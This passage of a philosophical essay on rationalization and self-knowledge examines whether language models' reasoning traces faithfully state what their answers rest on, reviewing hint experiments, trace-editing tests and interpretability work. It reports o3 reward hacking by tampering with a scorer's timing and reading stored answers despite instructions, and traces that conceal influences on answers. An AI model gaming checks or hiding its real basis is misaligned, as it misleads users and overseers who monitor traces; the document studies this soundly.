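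In the second experiment, observers watched another student receive her result and then heard the researchers explain that it was false. The observers' impressions of her ability persisted too. Vanity alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, because they had no need to protect a flattering view of somebody else.

This looks a lot like the case of Karen and the mixed-up test results. But Karen has forgotten that those results were her only evidence, whereas the students had only just learned that theirs were worthless. The students may have found new support for their beliefs before then. A student who thinks she has done well might remember that her friends always confide in her, and take this as a sign that she understands people. Her friends still confide in her after she learns that her result was random. She may not realize that she would never have thought their confiding was important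 without the false result.

In that case, she has lost track of how much her confidence depends on evidence she now rejects. She can be rationally criticized for this, but she is irrational in the strict sense only if she judges that she no longer has sufficient reason for her belief. The fact that she still holds the belief doesn't show that she makes this judgment.

Ross and colleagues also explained to some of the students how impressions can persist after the evidence for them has been discredited. This was generally enough to remove their false beliefs about themselves. Most of these students could apparently give up the belief once they saw why they still held it. The woman whose brother disappeared at sea already knows why she thinks he is alive, but knowing this doesn't help her give up the belief.

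People can even be unaware that they have changed their minds. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own opinions. Writing such an essay often shifts people's opinions towards what they wrote, if they believe they were free to refuse. Bem and McConnell then asked the participants what they had thought a week earlier. Those whose opinions had changed said they had held their new opinion all along. Someone like this can't correctly explain why she changed her mind, because she doesn't know that she did. But she doesn't believe anything against her own judgment, since her opinion and her judgment seem to have changed together.

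### When people get it right

Recent experiments give a more favorable picture of people's accuracy. In 2025, Morris, Carlson and colleagues measured how well people know what matters to them when they choose (*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*). Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, each described by nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much each feature had mattered to them. Another group did the same with movies, and had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen.

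To check these reports, the researchers worked out from each person's choices how much weight she had given each feature. In the simplest model, the value of a home is the sum of its scores on all the features, each multiplied by the weight of that feature:

value = (weight₁ × score₁) + (weight₂ × score₂) + … + (weight₉ × score₉)

For example, suppose a woman gives size a weight of 0.75, the kitchen a weight of 0.2, and everything else no weight. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen is worth 0.695 to her. One that scores 0.4 for size and 1 for its kitchen is worth only 0.5, so she should choose the bigger home. The researchers looked for the weights that best fitted all 100 choices. They also allowed for shortcuts, such as considering only one feature or treating every feature that matters as equally important.

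The weights people reported were close to the weights the researchers had calculated. The average correlation (1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship) was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies about homes, and 0.57 in the study about movies. The researchers described the study about homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of only 0.44.

The task was easy for participants who considered only one feature, because they only had to name it. About half of the people choosing homes considered only one, but without them the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about *how* they had combined the features. Between 35% and 47% described their method entirely correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

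Morris and colleagues also tested Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people explain themselves much as an outsider would. They showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for guessing the weights correctly. The participants weren't paid for accuracy, but their average correlation was still higher than the observers', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies. So the participants knew something that the observers couldn't learn from the choices or from general ideas about what people like. This may have been direct knowledge of how they had chosen, but the researchers accept that it could also have come from other self-knowledge, such as memories of past choices.

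The setting probably helped, because the researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they made their choices and had listed every relevant feature in a table. The people judging stockings had no table listing position as a feature. They were also unaware of the influence of something they would never have counted as a reason, whereas the people choosing homes were reporting on features they had treated as reasons. Colin might explain very accurately why he rented his flat and still not know that he is prejudiced against people from Hillside. Morris and colleagues warn that people may be less accurate, or less honest, about social biases.

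Even so, people sometimes recognize influences that they wouldn't offer as reasons. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, tested 727 people on 11 well-known biases, including the decoy effect, which Ariely demonstrated with subscriptions to The Economist, and the halo effect, which Nisbett and Wilson demonstrated with the teacher. After each task, participants reported whether and how the bias had influenced them. Across the tasks, reported and actual influence correlated at between 0.3 and 0.45, and many participants were almost perfectly accurate.

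A correlation of 0.45 means that people's reports account for only about 20% of the variation in how strongly the biases affected them. People knew much more about why they chose a home, but even this weaker correlation is hard to reconcile with the idea that such biases always operate outside our awareness.

### Reasons invented afterwards

A false explanation can also change what a person believes or does next. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) describes people who act first, then make up beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational, and then adopt them. This is rationalization in the everyday sense, not the philosophical one.

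In one of Cushman's examples, a woman who doesn't know that many snakes are venomous instinctively recoils from one. She then explains her reaction by supposing that snakes are dangerous, and comes to believe it. This belief didn't cause her to recoil, because she formed it afterward. But it is true of many snakes, and she can use it later, for instance to decide not to let her children play in long grass. Cushman calls such an explanation a "useful fiction".

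He thinks this often works because instincts, habits and social customs contain information we haven't put into words. Natural selection favored people who recoiled from snakes because snakes were dangerous. Similarly, women in Fiji avoid certain seafood while pregnant or nursing because custom forbids it. Most of the forbidden seafood is toxic and especially risky for babies, although few of the women know this in any detail. A woman who rationalizes the custom may conclude that the seafood is dangerous, and then decide not to feed it to someone who is ill.

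The woman who recoiled could also have concluded that snakes shoot crossbows, which would explain her reaction just as well. Cushman argues that good rationalization works like Bayesian inference, in which the probability of an explanation depends on how well it would explain the action and how likely it was to begin with. She already knows that animals can't use crossbows, so she should prefer the idea that snakes bite.

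Cushman calls rationalization rational because it tends to be useful and resembles a good form of inference. Scanlon uses "rational" in a different sense, but a woman who has convinced herself that snakes are dangerous isn't irrational in his sense either, since she now judges that there is good reason to believe they are.

Rationalization can extract useful information from an action only if the information is there. In an experiment that Cushman describes, researchers tricked people into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two vacation destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. People who thought they had chosen Greece began to like it more. They hadn't chosen anything, so they couldn't learn about Greece or their own wants from the supposed choice. Cushman can reply that a process that is useful on average will sometimes fail. But customs can also pass on prejudices. If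 Colin avoids people from Hillside because everyone around him does, and then decides that he does it because they are thieves, he has acquired a false belief and a reason to treat people badly.

Cushman is mainly concerned with actions, but something similar could happen to a belief. On the first day of the jury's discussions, Colin says he thinks the defendant is guilty because of the fingerprints, but this explanation is false. He then spends two days defending the fingerprint evidence against the other jurors' objections, and by the end the evidence does help to sustain his belief. If he lost his prejudice on the third day, he would still think the defendant was guilty. His explanation from the first day would then be true.

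## Does a model's reasoning trace state the basis of its answer?

Colin gives his reasons after making up his mind, but many language models write out some reasoning, called a *reasoning trace* or a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an article from the Canadian AI institute Amii, compares traces to what a tutor might say to a student. A trace has the form of a rationalizing explanation, since it presents considerations that seem to support the answer. Researchers call a trace *faithful* if it correctly states what the answer rests on.

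A model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time, and each time it processes the question and everything it has written so far. The trace can therefore affect the answer. But the model might get the answer directly from the question, in which case it would have given the same answer whatever the trace contained.

Philosophers introduced the basing relation to talk about beliefs, and it is controversial whether language models have any. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes our learning something from a model from the model's knowing it. The paper therefore calls it too simple to argue that a model knows, and so believes, what the capital of France is because it names the city correctly. We can still study what produces a model's answer without settling whether the model has beliefs, and this is roughly how a causal theory of basing treats a belief. A doxastic theory is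 harder to apply, because it depends on what the believer thinks is a good reason.

### Right, supported, or resting on the trace?

In one problem from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 30% of an imaginary people called the Huhulians own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The task is to find the percentage of all Huhulians who have at least four. In its reasoning trace, the model multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 to get 7.2%, and it then chose 7.2% from five options.

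The answer is right and the trace supports it, as a reader can check by multiplying. But if the question had come with a note giving 7.2% as the official answer, the model might have chosen 7.2% because of the note and written exactly the same multiplication. Checking the multiplication therefore doesn't show whether the answer rests on the trace.

An answer can also be right when the trace doesn't support it. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested models on problems from the Putnam, a very difficult mathematics competition. One problem is to find the positive whole numbers *n* for which there are positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* such that 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered that only *n* = 1 works. But in its trace, it tried only one example for *n* = 2, which failed, and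 then claimed that a "careful examination" had ruled out every *n* from 2 upward, though the trace contained no such examination.

The answer may have rested on that one failed example, which would be a very poor basis, or on something the trace left out. The model may have seen the solution during training, though Arcuschin and colleagues also found such shortcuts in problems from an exam that came out after the models' training data ended.

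### Planting a hint

The best-known test of faithfulness resembles the stocking experiment. Researchers add a hint to a question, see whether the model changes its answer to the hinted one, and check whether the trace mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this method in 2023. They showed that features such as a supposed expert's suggestion influenced models' answers, although the traces never mentioned these features.

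In a hypothetical run of the test, a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions and chooses option C for 20. Researchers then add "A professor thinks the answer is C" to every question. The model now chooses C for 70 questions, including the original 20, so the hint appears to have changed 50 answers. If the traces for 15 of those 50 answers mention the professor, the disclosure rate is 30%. The traces for the original 20 don't count, because the model chose C for those questions without the hint.

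In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint. According to Young, they found disclosure rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Young used the same kinds of hint on 12 models and 498 questions. For each question, he chose a wrong answer at random and hinted at it in different ways. For example, he attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, told the model that it had given this answer in an earlier conversation, or said that the answer came from unauthorized access to the answer key. The model switched to the hinted answer in about 29% of the runs with a hint.

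Young had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge the traces from these 10,276 switches. It counted 69.7% as acknowledging the hint. The share ranged from 39.7% for one model to 89.9% for another. Models acknowledged the unauthorized answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor 53.9%, and their own supposed earlier answer 35.5%.

These figures depend heavily on the judge. Young also ran a keyword search, with a panel of three models deciding the unclear cases, and it gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint it gave 97.3%, compared with Claude's 53.9%. The keyword search counted any trace with a phrase like "the professor believes", whereas Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A trace containing "The professor believes it's C, but let me check" would be counted by the keyword search but might well be rejected by Claude. The ranking of models changed too,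 with Qwen3.5-27B first under one method and seventh under the other.

Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. To explain the difference, he suggests that his hints were more explicit, that DeepSeek may have updated the model, and that his judge may have been more lenient. So we should not treat any of these percentages as a fixed property of a model.

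He also compared the traces with the final answers that users see. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young thinks this suggests that models recognize the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. But he had instructed the models to select exactly one option, so it isn't surprising that their answers often left out the hint.

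### An omitted influence and a misstated basis

Suppose a model switches its answer to C because of a professor's hint, and its trace gives an argument for C without mentioning the professor. This could have happened in two ways.

The hint might have led the model to write an argument for C, and that argument might then have produced the answer. If so, the trace correctly states what the answer rests on but omits the hint's influence. Similarly, Oliver doesn't mention the gullibility that led him to his premise, but he hasn't misreported his reasons.

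The hint might instead have produced the answer directly, with the argument making no difference. Then the trace *misstates* the basis. This is closer to Colin citing the fingerprints, or to Goldman's reading of Lehrer's lawyer, in which the proof plays no part in the lawyer's belief.

The hint test counts both traces as failures to disclose. Some influences are also not things anyone would offer as a reason. One of Young's hints only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and an answer's position isn't evidence for it. But a professor's opinion is evidence, so if a model's answer rests partly on that opinion, a trace that leaves it out gives an incomplete account of the basis, even if the rest of the trace is accurate.

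An influence that the trace omits can matter a great deal to the reader. If the model would have argued just as persuasively for B had the professor favored B, the reader should be less impressed by its argument for C. In Young's experiment every hint pointed to a wrong answer, so when a hint led a model to argue for that answer, the argument must have contained a mistake or a false premise, unless the answer key was wrong.

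Leaving a hint out of a reasoning trace may be less misleading when the hint points to the right answer, because the model can then find a sound argument that doesn't need the hint. Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. Young reports that the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in their study but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If the helpful hints led it to properly solve puzzles it would otherwise have got wrong, many of those traces could have been accurate about what the answers rested on, but the disclosure rate alone doesn't show whether they were.

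### Cutting and editing the trace

Another kind of test changes the trace but not the question. Lanham and colleagues ran such tests in 2023 on a large model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 traces for each question, most of them three to six sentences long. In one experiment they cut each trace off after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on, and made the model answer from what was left. In another they had a second model insert a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued the trace from there and answered.

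The results varied widely by subject. Having the trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

If editing a trace changes the answer, the answer depends on the trace, but not necessarily on its argument. In the problem about televisions, the second model changed 24% to 20%. The edited trace then correctly gave 20% of 30% as 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and ended by giving 4.67% as the right choice. The model changed its answer to 4.67%, although 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%. The arithmetic doesn't support that answer, and the model may simply have copied it from the last line.

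An answer may rest on the trace even if editing the trace doesn't change the answer. If a reliable witness had also convinced Ruth that the defendant was guilty, she would still think so without the fingerprints. Similarly, a model may use its trace to answer a science question that it could have answered without one.

The table shows the results the two tests would give for three models that switch their answer to C after a hint. All three write an argument for C that doesn't mention the hint. In the editing test, researchers leave the hint in the question but edit the argument so that it no longer supports C.

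| What the answer rests on | Hint test | Editing test | Does the trace state the basis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument, which the hint led the model to write | No disclosure | Answer changes | Yes |
| The hint alone | No disclosure | Answer stays the same | No |
| The hint and the argument, either of which would be enough | No disclosure | Answer stays the same | Only in part |

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026), a philosophical paper, is more pessimistic about models in general and argues that their outputs "systematically lack proper basing relations". It describes models that act correctly but give faulty explanations, and models that diagnose a problem correctly but don't solve it. Success doesn't come from a correct explanation in either case.

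Such failures show that a correct explanation doesn't guarantee a correct action. Some answers may still rest on the reasoning before them, just as other jurors may rely on fingerprints even if Colin doesn't. The algebra results are hard to explain unless many of those answers depended on something in the traces.

### Following a hint through the trace

We could distinguish the last two models in the table by removing the hint and leaving the argument. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* using causal mediation analysis, which separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the trace.

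They had a model write one trace for the plain question and another for the question with a hint. They then mixed the questions and traces and measured how probable the hinted answer became:

direct effect = p(question with hint, original trace) − p(plain question, original trace)

indirect effect = p(plain question, trace written after the hint) − p(plain question, original trace)

In a made-up example, C has a probability of 10% when the model has the plain question and its original trace. Adding the hint to the question but keeping that trace raises the probability to 25%, so the direct effect is 15 percentage points. Keeping the plain question but substituting the trace written after the hint raises the probability from 10% to 60%, so the indirect effect is 50 points. Most of the hint's influence in this example passes through the trace.

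Zaman and Srivastava looked at traces that didn't mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, they found a clear indirect effect for all three of their smaller models on all three sets of questions, and the direct effect was often about as large. When the hint was an answer key in the question's metadata, the direct effect was usually larger, which suggests that the traces left out much of what the answers rested on. When the hint was a black square next to an option, the indirect effect was usually larger, so the answers depended on the traces even though the traces didn't mention the square.

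Even a large indirect effect doesn't prove that an answer rests on the *argument* in the trace. If the trace contains the words "so the answer is C", the model could be copying the C, as it may have done in the television problem.

Zaman and Srivastava also applied an editing test to traces that had failed the hint test. They replaced each trace with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. It changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time for one model with one kind of hint. So many traces fail one test and pass the other, as we would expect if the tests measure different things. Their method for detecting mentions of a hint missed more than two-thirds of them, but they got similar results when they kept only traces with no words from the hint.

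Their other argument is weaker. They generated many traces for each question and found that, with the professor hint, one model had about a 90% chance of mentioning the professor in at least one of 16 traces. They take this as evidence that most of the traces were incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a 13% chance of a mention in each trace would be enough to produce roughly that figure, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 89%. An occasional mention doesn't show what the answers rested on in the other traces.

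Zaman and Srivastava reply that for other kinds of hint, the chance of at least one mention hardly rose with more attempts, which they think random variation can't explain. But random variation could explain this if mentions of those hints are extremely rare. If each trace had a 0.1% chance of containing a mention, 16 attempts would raise the chance of at least one to only about 1.6%.

### Reversed questions

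People who use language models don't usually plant hints. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful traces without using hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions in which the second question reversed the first, so the right answer was "yes" to one and "no" to the other.

For example, they asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro. In the trace they print, the model placed the river in India and the salt flat in Argentina, reasoned that a place in the Northern Hemisphere can't be south of one in the Southern Hemisphere, and correctly answered "no". By the same reasoning, it should have answered "yes" when asked whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. Instead it wrote that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents, and answered "no" again. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered "no"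 to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model did much worse on one version and its mistakes fitted a general leaning towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. By this standard, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it wrote a long trace first, on 0.04% (two pairs).

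For a typical model, the two traces in about half of the unfaithful pairs used the same style of argument but different facts, such as two release dates for the same movie. One explanation is that the model leans towards "yes" and so writes whichever date supports that answer. Another is that the wording of a question affects which date the model retrieves. Arcuschin and colleagues favor the first, partly because they found signs of the leaning inside models before the trace began, but they accept that they haven't established the direction of causation.

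Suppose the leaning does come first. A trace with a false date might still state what the answer rests on, because the leaning could lead the model to write the false date, and the date could then lead it to answer "yes". We could test this by correcting the date in the trace and seeing whether the answer changed. If it stayed the same, the leaning would be enough to produce it, and we would have reason to suspect that the false date had not affected the answer.

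The low rates for the best models are encouraging, but they don't mean that nearly all of those models' traces are faithful. A model that answers both questions correctly passes the test even if its traces have no effect on its answers. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that consistent behavior is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

### Looking inside the model

All these experiments compare a model's inputs with its outputs, but researchers can also examine what happens in between. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude's internal mechanisms and found that when a user suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from it to find steps that would lead there.

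Suppose the last step of a problem is to double a number, and the user suggests that the answer is 46. A model working backwards would write that the number is 23, and that doubling it gives 46. The trace would present 23 as the result of the earlier calculations, when the model got it by halving the suggested answer. The students who watched the cold teacher made a similar mistake when they said his accent had made them dislike him.

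An editing test might not detect this. If we changed 23 to 30, the model might well answer 60, and we would correctly conclude that its answer depended on the trace. But the trace would still be wrong about where the 23 came from.

A newer method, the Jacobian lens, lists the words a model is poised to produce at a given moment, whether or not it goes on to produce them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the method, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces that paper for general readers. While a model processes text, it stores information as long lists of numbers. The researchers calculated how a small change in these numbers would affect the model's later words, and averaged the results over a thousand sample texts. They could then translate the numbers at any moment into the words those numbers generally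 make more likely.

When told to count to five and "introspect deeply", Claude Sonnet 4.5 just counted to five. But the lens picked up words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the instruction nor the output. It might similarly pick up "professor" in a model whose trace never mentions one.

Finding the word there wouldn't show that the answer rested on the professor's opinion. Colin has the fingerprints in mind throughout the trial, but his belief doesn't rest on them. To learn whether a representation affects the answer, researchers have to change it, as they can with this method. When they suppressed the whole set of such representations, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at more complex reasoning. In its basic form, the lens also finds only concepts that correspond to single items in the model's vocabulary.

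Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, use a related technique to follow how ideas develop inside a model as it writes each word of a trace, then train a program to recognize the patterns that accompany unfaithful reasoning. Such a program could help show where a trace goes wrong. But it must learn from traces that somebody has already classified, and if the classification treats every omitted influence as a misstated basis, the program will learn to do the same.

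### When a model needs its trace

The strongest reason to trust traces is that models can't do some tasks without them. Most people can't multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads, so if someone does it on paper and gets the right answer, the intermediate results are almost certainly part of how she got it.

Lanham and colleagues found some support for this. The model's answers depended most on the trace when it was solving algebra problems. It got only 28% of these right without a trace and 43% with one, while guessing among the five options would have given about 20%. On the easier set of science questions, it got 96% right either way, and the trace hardly ever changed its answer. The researchers also asked models to add between two and 16 numbers, and the models relied more on their traces for the harder sums.

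A trace might help only because it gives the model more time to process the question, or because its wording contains hidden information. Lanham and colleagues tested both possibilities. Replacing the trace with rows of dots gave no better accuracy than leaving it out, and rewording it made little difference. So the help seems to have come from the ordinary meaning of the traces.

But a model can rely on a trace without benefiting from it. On a set of logic questions, the traces changed many answers but raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, so some of those answers presumably rested on bad arguments. A task that is hard for one model may also be easy for a larger one. On seven of the eight sets of questions, a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) changed its answer after writing a trace more often than a model with 175 billion did. Both models are old, and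 a current one could probably solve many of these problems without a trace.

Even when a model needs a trace for part of a task, the trace may omit something that affects the answer. A model might need to write out a long calculation but choose between two ways of rounding the result because of a hint. The trace would correctly state most of the basis for the answer but omit the hint that decided it.

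These limits matter to companies that read traces to check whether a model is doing something it shouldn't. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor through its traces than its predecessor. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) recommends against treating a trace as a sufficient explanation without further checks, such as changing the input or the model's internal states and seeing what happens to the answer.

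The basis of a model's answer matters less to a user who can check the argument herself. If the trace contains a valid proof, she can accept the conclusion whatever the answer was based on. The basis matters more when a model, like the biased member of the hiring panel, has to choose between two equally skilled applicants. Reading the trace more carefully won't reveal what decided the choice, but swapping the applicants' names and running the model again might.

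## Can a model's answer go against its own reasoning?

Some models give answers that contradict their own reasoning traces. For example, a model might work through a patient's symptoms in its trace, conclude that the rash is measles, and then answer "allergy". This looks like irrationality in Scanlon's strict sense. A biased hiring panel, by contrast, can at least point to skills that its chosen candidate really has.

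To be irrational in that sense, the model would have to *judge* that the symptoms count decisively against an allergy, and its answer would have to express a belief that the patient has one. A doctor who concluded "measles" but ticked the wrong box on a form would only have made a slip. She wouldn't believe the rash was an allergy, and she would correct the form as soon as she looked at it.

### Pressing the wrong button

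Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, had Google's Gemma 2 27B play a game with colored buttons. Each button paid rewards that varied around a hidden average, so a player had to balance pressing buttons that had paid well against trying others that might pay better. The researchers told the model to follow a standard method that gives each button a score. In one printed example, the model used this version:

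score = average reward so far + √(2 × ln(total presses) / presses of this button)

The second term gives a bonus to buttons the player has rarely pressed. The bonus is infinite for a button she has never pressed, so the method tries every button once before repeating any.

The model played 64 games of 50 presses each. Before each press it had to calculate a score for each button, and the researchers counted its trace as correct if the right button had the highest score, even if the arithmetic was rough. 87% of the traces were correct. But when the trace was correct, the model pressed the top-scoring button only 21% of the time and the "greedy" button, the best of those it had already tried, 58% of the time (64% according to the paper's introduction).

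Every time the model made a greedy mistake, the top-scoring button it passed over was one it had never pressed. If the model had already tried it, that button would also have been the best of those tried, and the researchers would have counted pressing it as correct.

In the printed example, the model had pressed blue four times and green seven times. It gave blue a score of 1.17, green 1.47, and every other button infinity. It then wrote that green had the highest score, and pressed green. Its action agreed with the conclusion of its trace, but that conclusion contradicted the scores in the same trace. This makes the model more like Tom, whose beliefs about Superman can't all be true, than like the woman who knows she should stop believing that her brother is alive.

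*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this "knowing-doing gap" as difficulty in carrying out a procedure that the model can describe, and suggests having an ordinary program carry it out. Similarly, a child who can recite the rules of long division but gets the answer wrong isn't defying her own judgment. Consistent with this reading, Gemma 2 27B did almost as well as the standard method when Schmied and colleagues made it try every button at the start of a game.

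### Instructions, norms and judgments

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) seems to describe a model that acted against its own understanding of what the user wanted. METR, an organization that tests advanced AI systems, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a calculation. Instead, o3 wrote code that found the answer the scoring system had already computed, and that tampered with the timing so the program appeared to run almost instantly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

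That doesn't show that o3 judged it shouldn't cheat. A burglar can know that the owner doesn't want him in the house without judging that he shouldn't be there. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploits *were* what the user wanted, so in those cases it wasn't even going against what it thought the user wanted.

Going against one's own judgment is different from breaking an instruction or going against a norm one has stated. Suppose a judge tells the jurors not to discuss the trial at home, and Ruth, one of the jurors, tells her husband about it. She has broken an instruction. If she has also told the other jurors that decent people keep such things to themselves, she has gone against a norm she stated. But she may have said that only to fit in, and may see no harm in telling her husband. She goes against her own judgment only if she thinks that, all things considered, she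 shouldn't tell him.

METR has good evidence that models break instructions. On another task, it added instructions not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, and o3 still planned to exploit the scoring in most runs. METR also reports that models claim they would never do such things, so they break norms they have stated. But nobody asked o3 whether it had decisive reason not to cheat, and if someone had, its answer might not have been sincere. In the traces METR reviewed, the models openly discussed the exploits, so in those cases their written reasoning agreed with their actions.

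The button game has the same limitation. Gemma was told to follow the method, so it broke an instruction by pressing green. But working out which button a method recommends is different from judging that one ought to press it.

### Traces that end in a different answer

In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for mismatches between reasoning and answer that arise without planted hints or other interference. They trained four Qwen models to answer questions about images, rewarding them for right answers in the right format. They then had GPT-5 compare the conclusion of each reasoning trace with the final answer. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the two did not match in 8% to 16% of responses, depending on the test.

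The smallest model's mismatch rate on one set of visual puzzles was 100%. That rate can't show how often the model went against its own reasoning, because the researchers also counted a mismatch when a trace had no identifiable conclusion, and small models may write traces with very little in them. When the trace and the answer didn't match, the answer was more often right. Cao and colleagues suggest this is because the training rewarded right answers whether or not the trace led to them.

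In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) changed the endings of reasoning traces to favor a different option and had six models answer from the altered traces. On difficult science questions, the answers matched the new endings only 20% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. In one example, a trace about Tunisia ended with option B. The model chose B when it had to answer immediately, but A when it could write an explanation first.

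Xiong and colleagues accept that a mismatch between a model's reasoning and its answer isn't always a failure, since the earlier steps may support a better answer than the ending does. Similarly, if someone forged the last line of your notes, you would be right to ignore it. The Tunisian example also suggests that the model may have done the equivalent of changing its mind while writing the explanation.

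*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports nearly the opposite result. When a trace had correct steps but a wrong last line, the models mostly gave the answer in the last line, although they could often work out the right answer from the steps alone. These answers matched the trace's conclusion but contradicted its steps, so we have to decide which part of the trace to treat as the model's judgment before asking whether the model went against its reasoning.

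Some apparent mismatches between a model's reasoning and its answer aren't real. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) shows that the rule a program uses to pick out a model's final answer can affect which answer the model seems to have given. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer treatment, models mentioned the correct next step in their reasoning but didn't reflect it in their decision in 3.1% to 9.1% of cases. Often the model had listed several acceptable treatments and asked for more information, so mentioning the correct one didn't mean it had judged that treatment to be the best.

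In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), models cited the relevant evidence and then adopted another model's wrong answer. They might have ignored what they took the evidence to show, or they might have deferred to the other model as a better judge of the evidence, as Sam the detective could have deferred to his partner.

### Defiance, or a trace that never mattered?

Suppose there is no such explanation for the medical case. The trace ends with a clear diagnosis of measles, but the model answers "allergy". If the trace expresses the model's judgment, the answer goes against that judgment. But the model may write out reasoning only because its training rewarded it for doing so. In that case the answer was never based on the trace, and there may be no judgment for it to go against. In the same way, a student might decide on "allergy" after glancing at a photograph of the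 rash, then copy out a textbook's discussion of measles because the examiner wants to see working.

The editing tests used to study faithfulness can't distinguish an answer that goes against the trace from one that has nothing to do with it, because changing the trace's conclusion might leave the answer unchanged in both cases. We need evidence about whether the model makes the judgment at all.

One way to get some is to ask the same question in many wordings. The table shows three made-up sets of results for 100 wordings.

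| Traces that conclude "measles" | Answers of "allergy" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | 3 | The model occasionally slips when giving its answer |
| 52 | 96 | The answer has a steady basis, but the traces express no steady judgment |
| 97 | 96 | The traces and the answers steadily conflict |

Only the last result looks like strict irrationality, and even that could come from a model that recites the textbook every time. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) describes a related method in which a model finishes the same trace from many intermediate points. Choosing the most frequent answer improved accuracy by up to 13% on one mathematics competition, so a model's final answer can differ from the one its reasoning usually leads to.

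We would learn more by seeing what else the model does with its conclusion. We could ask it to choose a drug for the patient and decide whether to warn his school. If it plans for measles every time, "allergy" was probably a slip. But if it consistently plans for an allergy, and also tells anyone who asks that the evidence rules it out, it is much more like the woman who pays the rent on her brother's flat.

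Agolli sets similar conditions in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026). A model's belief should serve as a premise in further reasoning and guide its actions. Its judgment against the belief should affect how it reports its conclusion and whether it asks for a check.

Researchers can also look for the judgment inside the model. Agolli cites work by Orgad and colleagues, who trained a simple program to detect a model's mistakes from its internal states. On one set of questions, the program scored 0.85 and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So a model can contain information about its mistakes that doesn't show up in its answers about them. But it is hard to call that information the model's judgment if the model never uses it.

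Agolli therefore proposes an experiment that changes the internal states. In his example, an AI agent correctly concludes that a program has a security flaw. A reviewer with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong, and the agent accepts the warning but keeps its conclusion. Researchers would first alter the internal signal that makes the agent keep its conclusion, such as its confidence, and see whether the agent gives up the conclusion without changing its assessment of its own reasoning. Then they would alter the reviewer's record and see whether the assessment changes while the conclusion stays the same.

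If both things happened, the agent would seem to have two attitudes with separate grounds, rather than one attitude that it expresses inconsistently. Agolli acknowledges that existing findings don't establish that any current system works this way.

### Does a model judge anything?

So far we have assumed that a model could have judgment-sensitive attitudes. One argument that it could at least have beliefs comes from interpretationism. As *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) explains it, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if its behavior is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. People meet this condition and apples don't. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that we can predict the behavior of highly capable models well by attributing beliefs to them, though this isn't necessarily true of early models. It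 grants that a skeptic could accept this result and still deny that the models believe anything.

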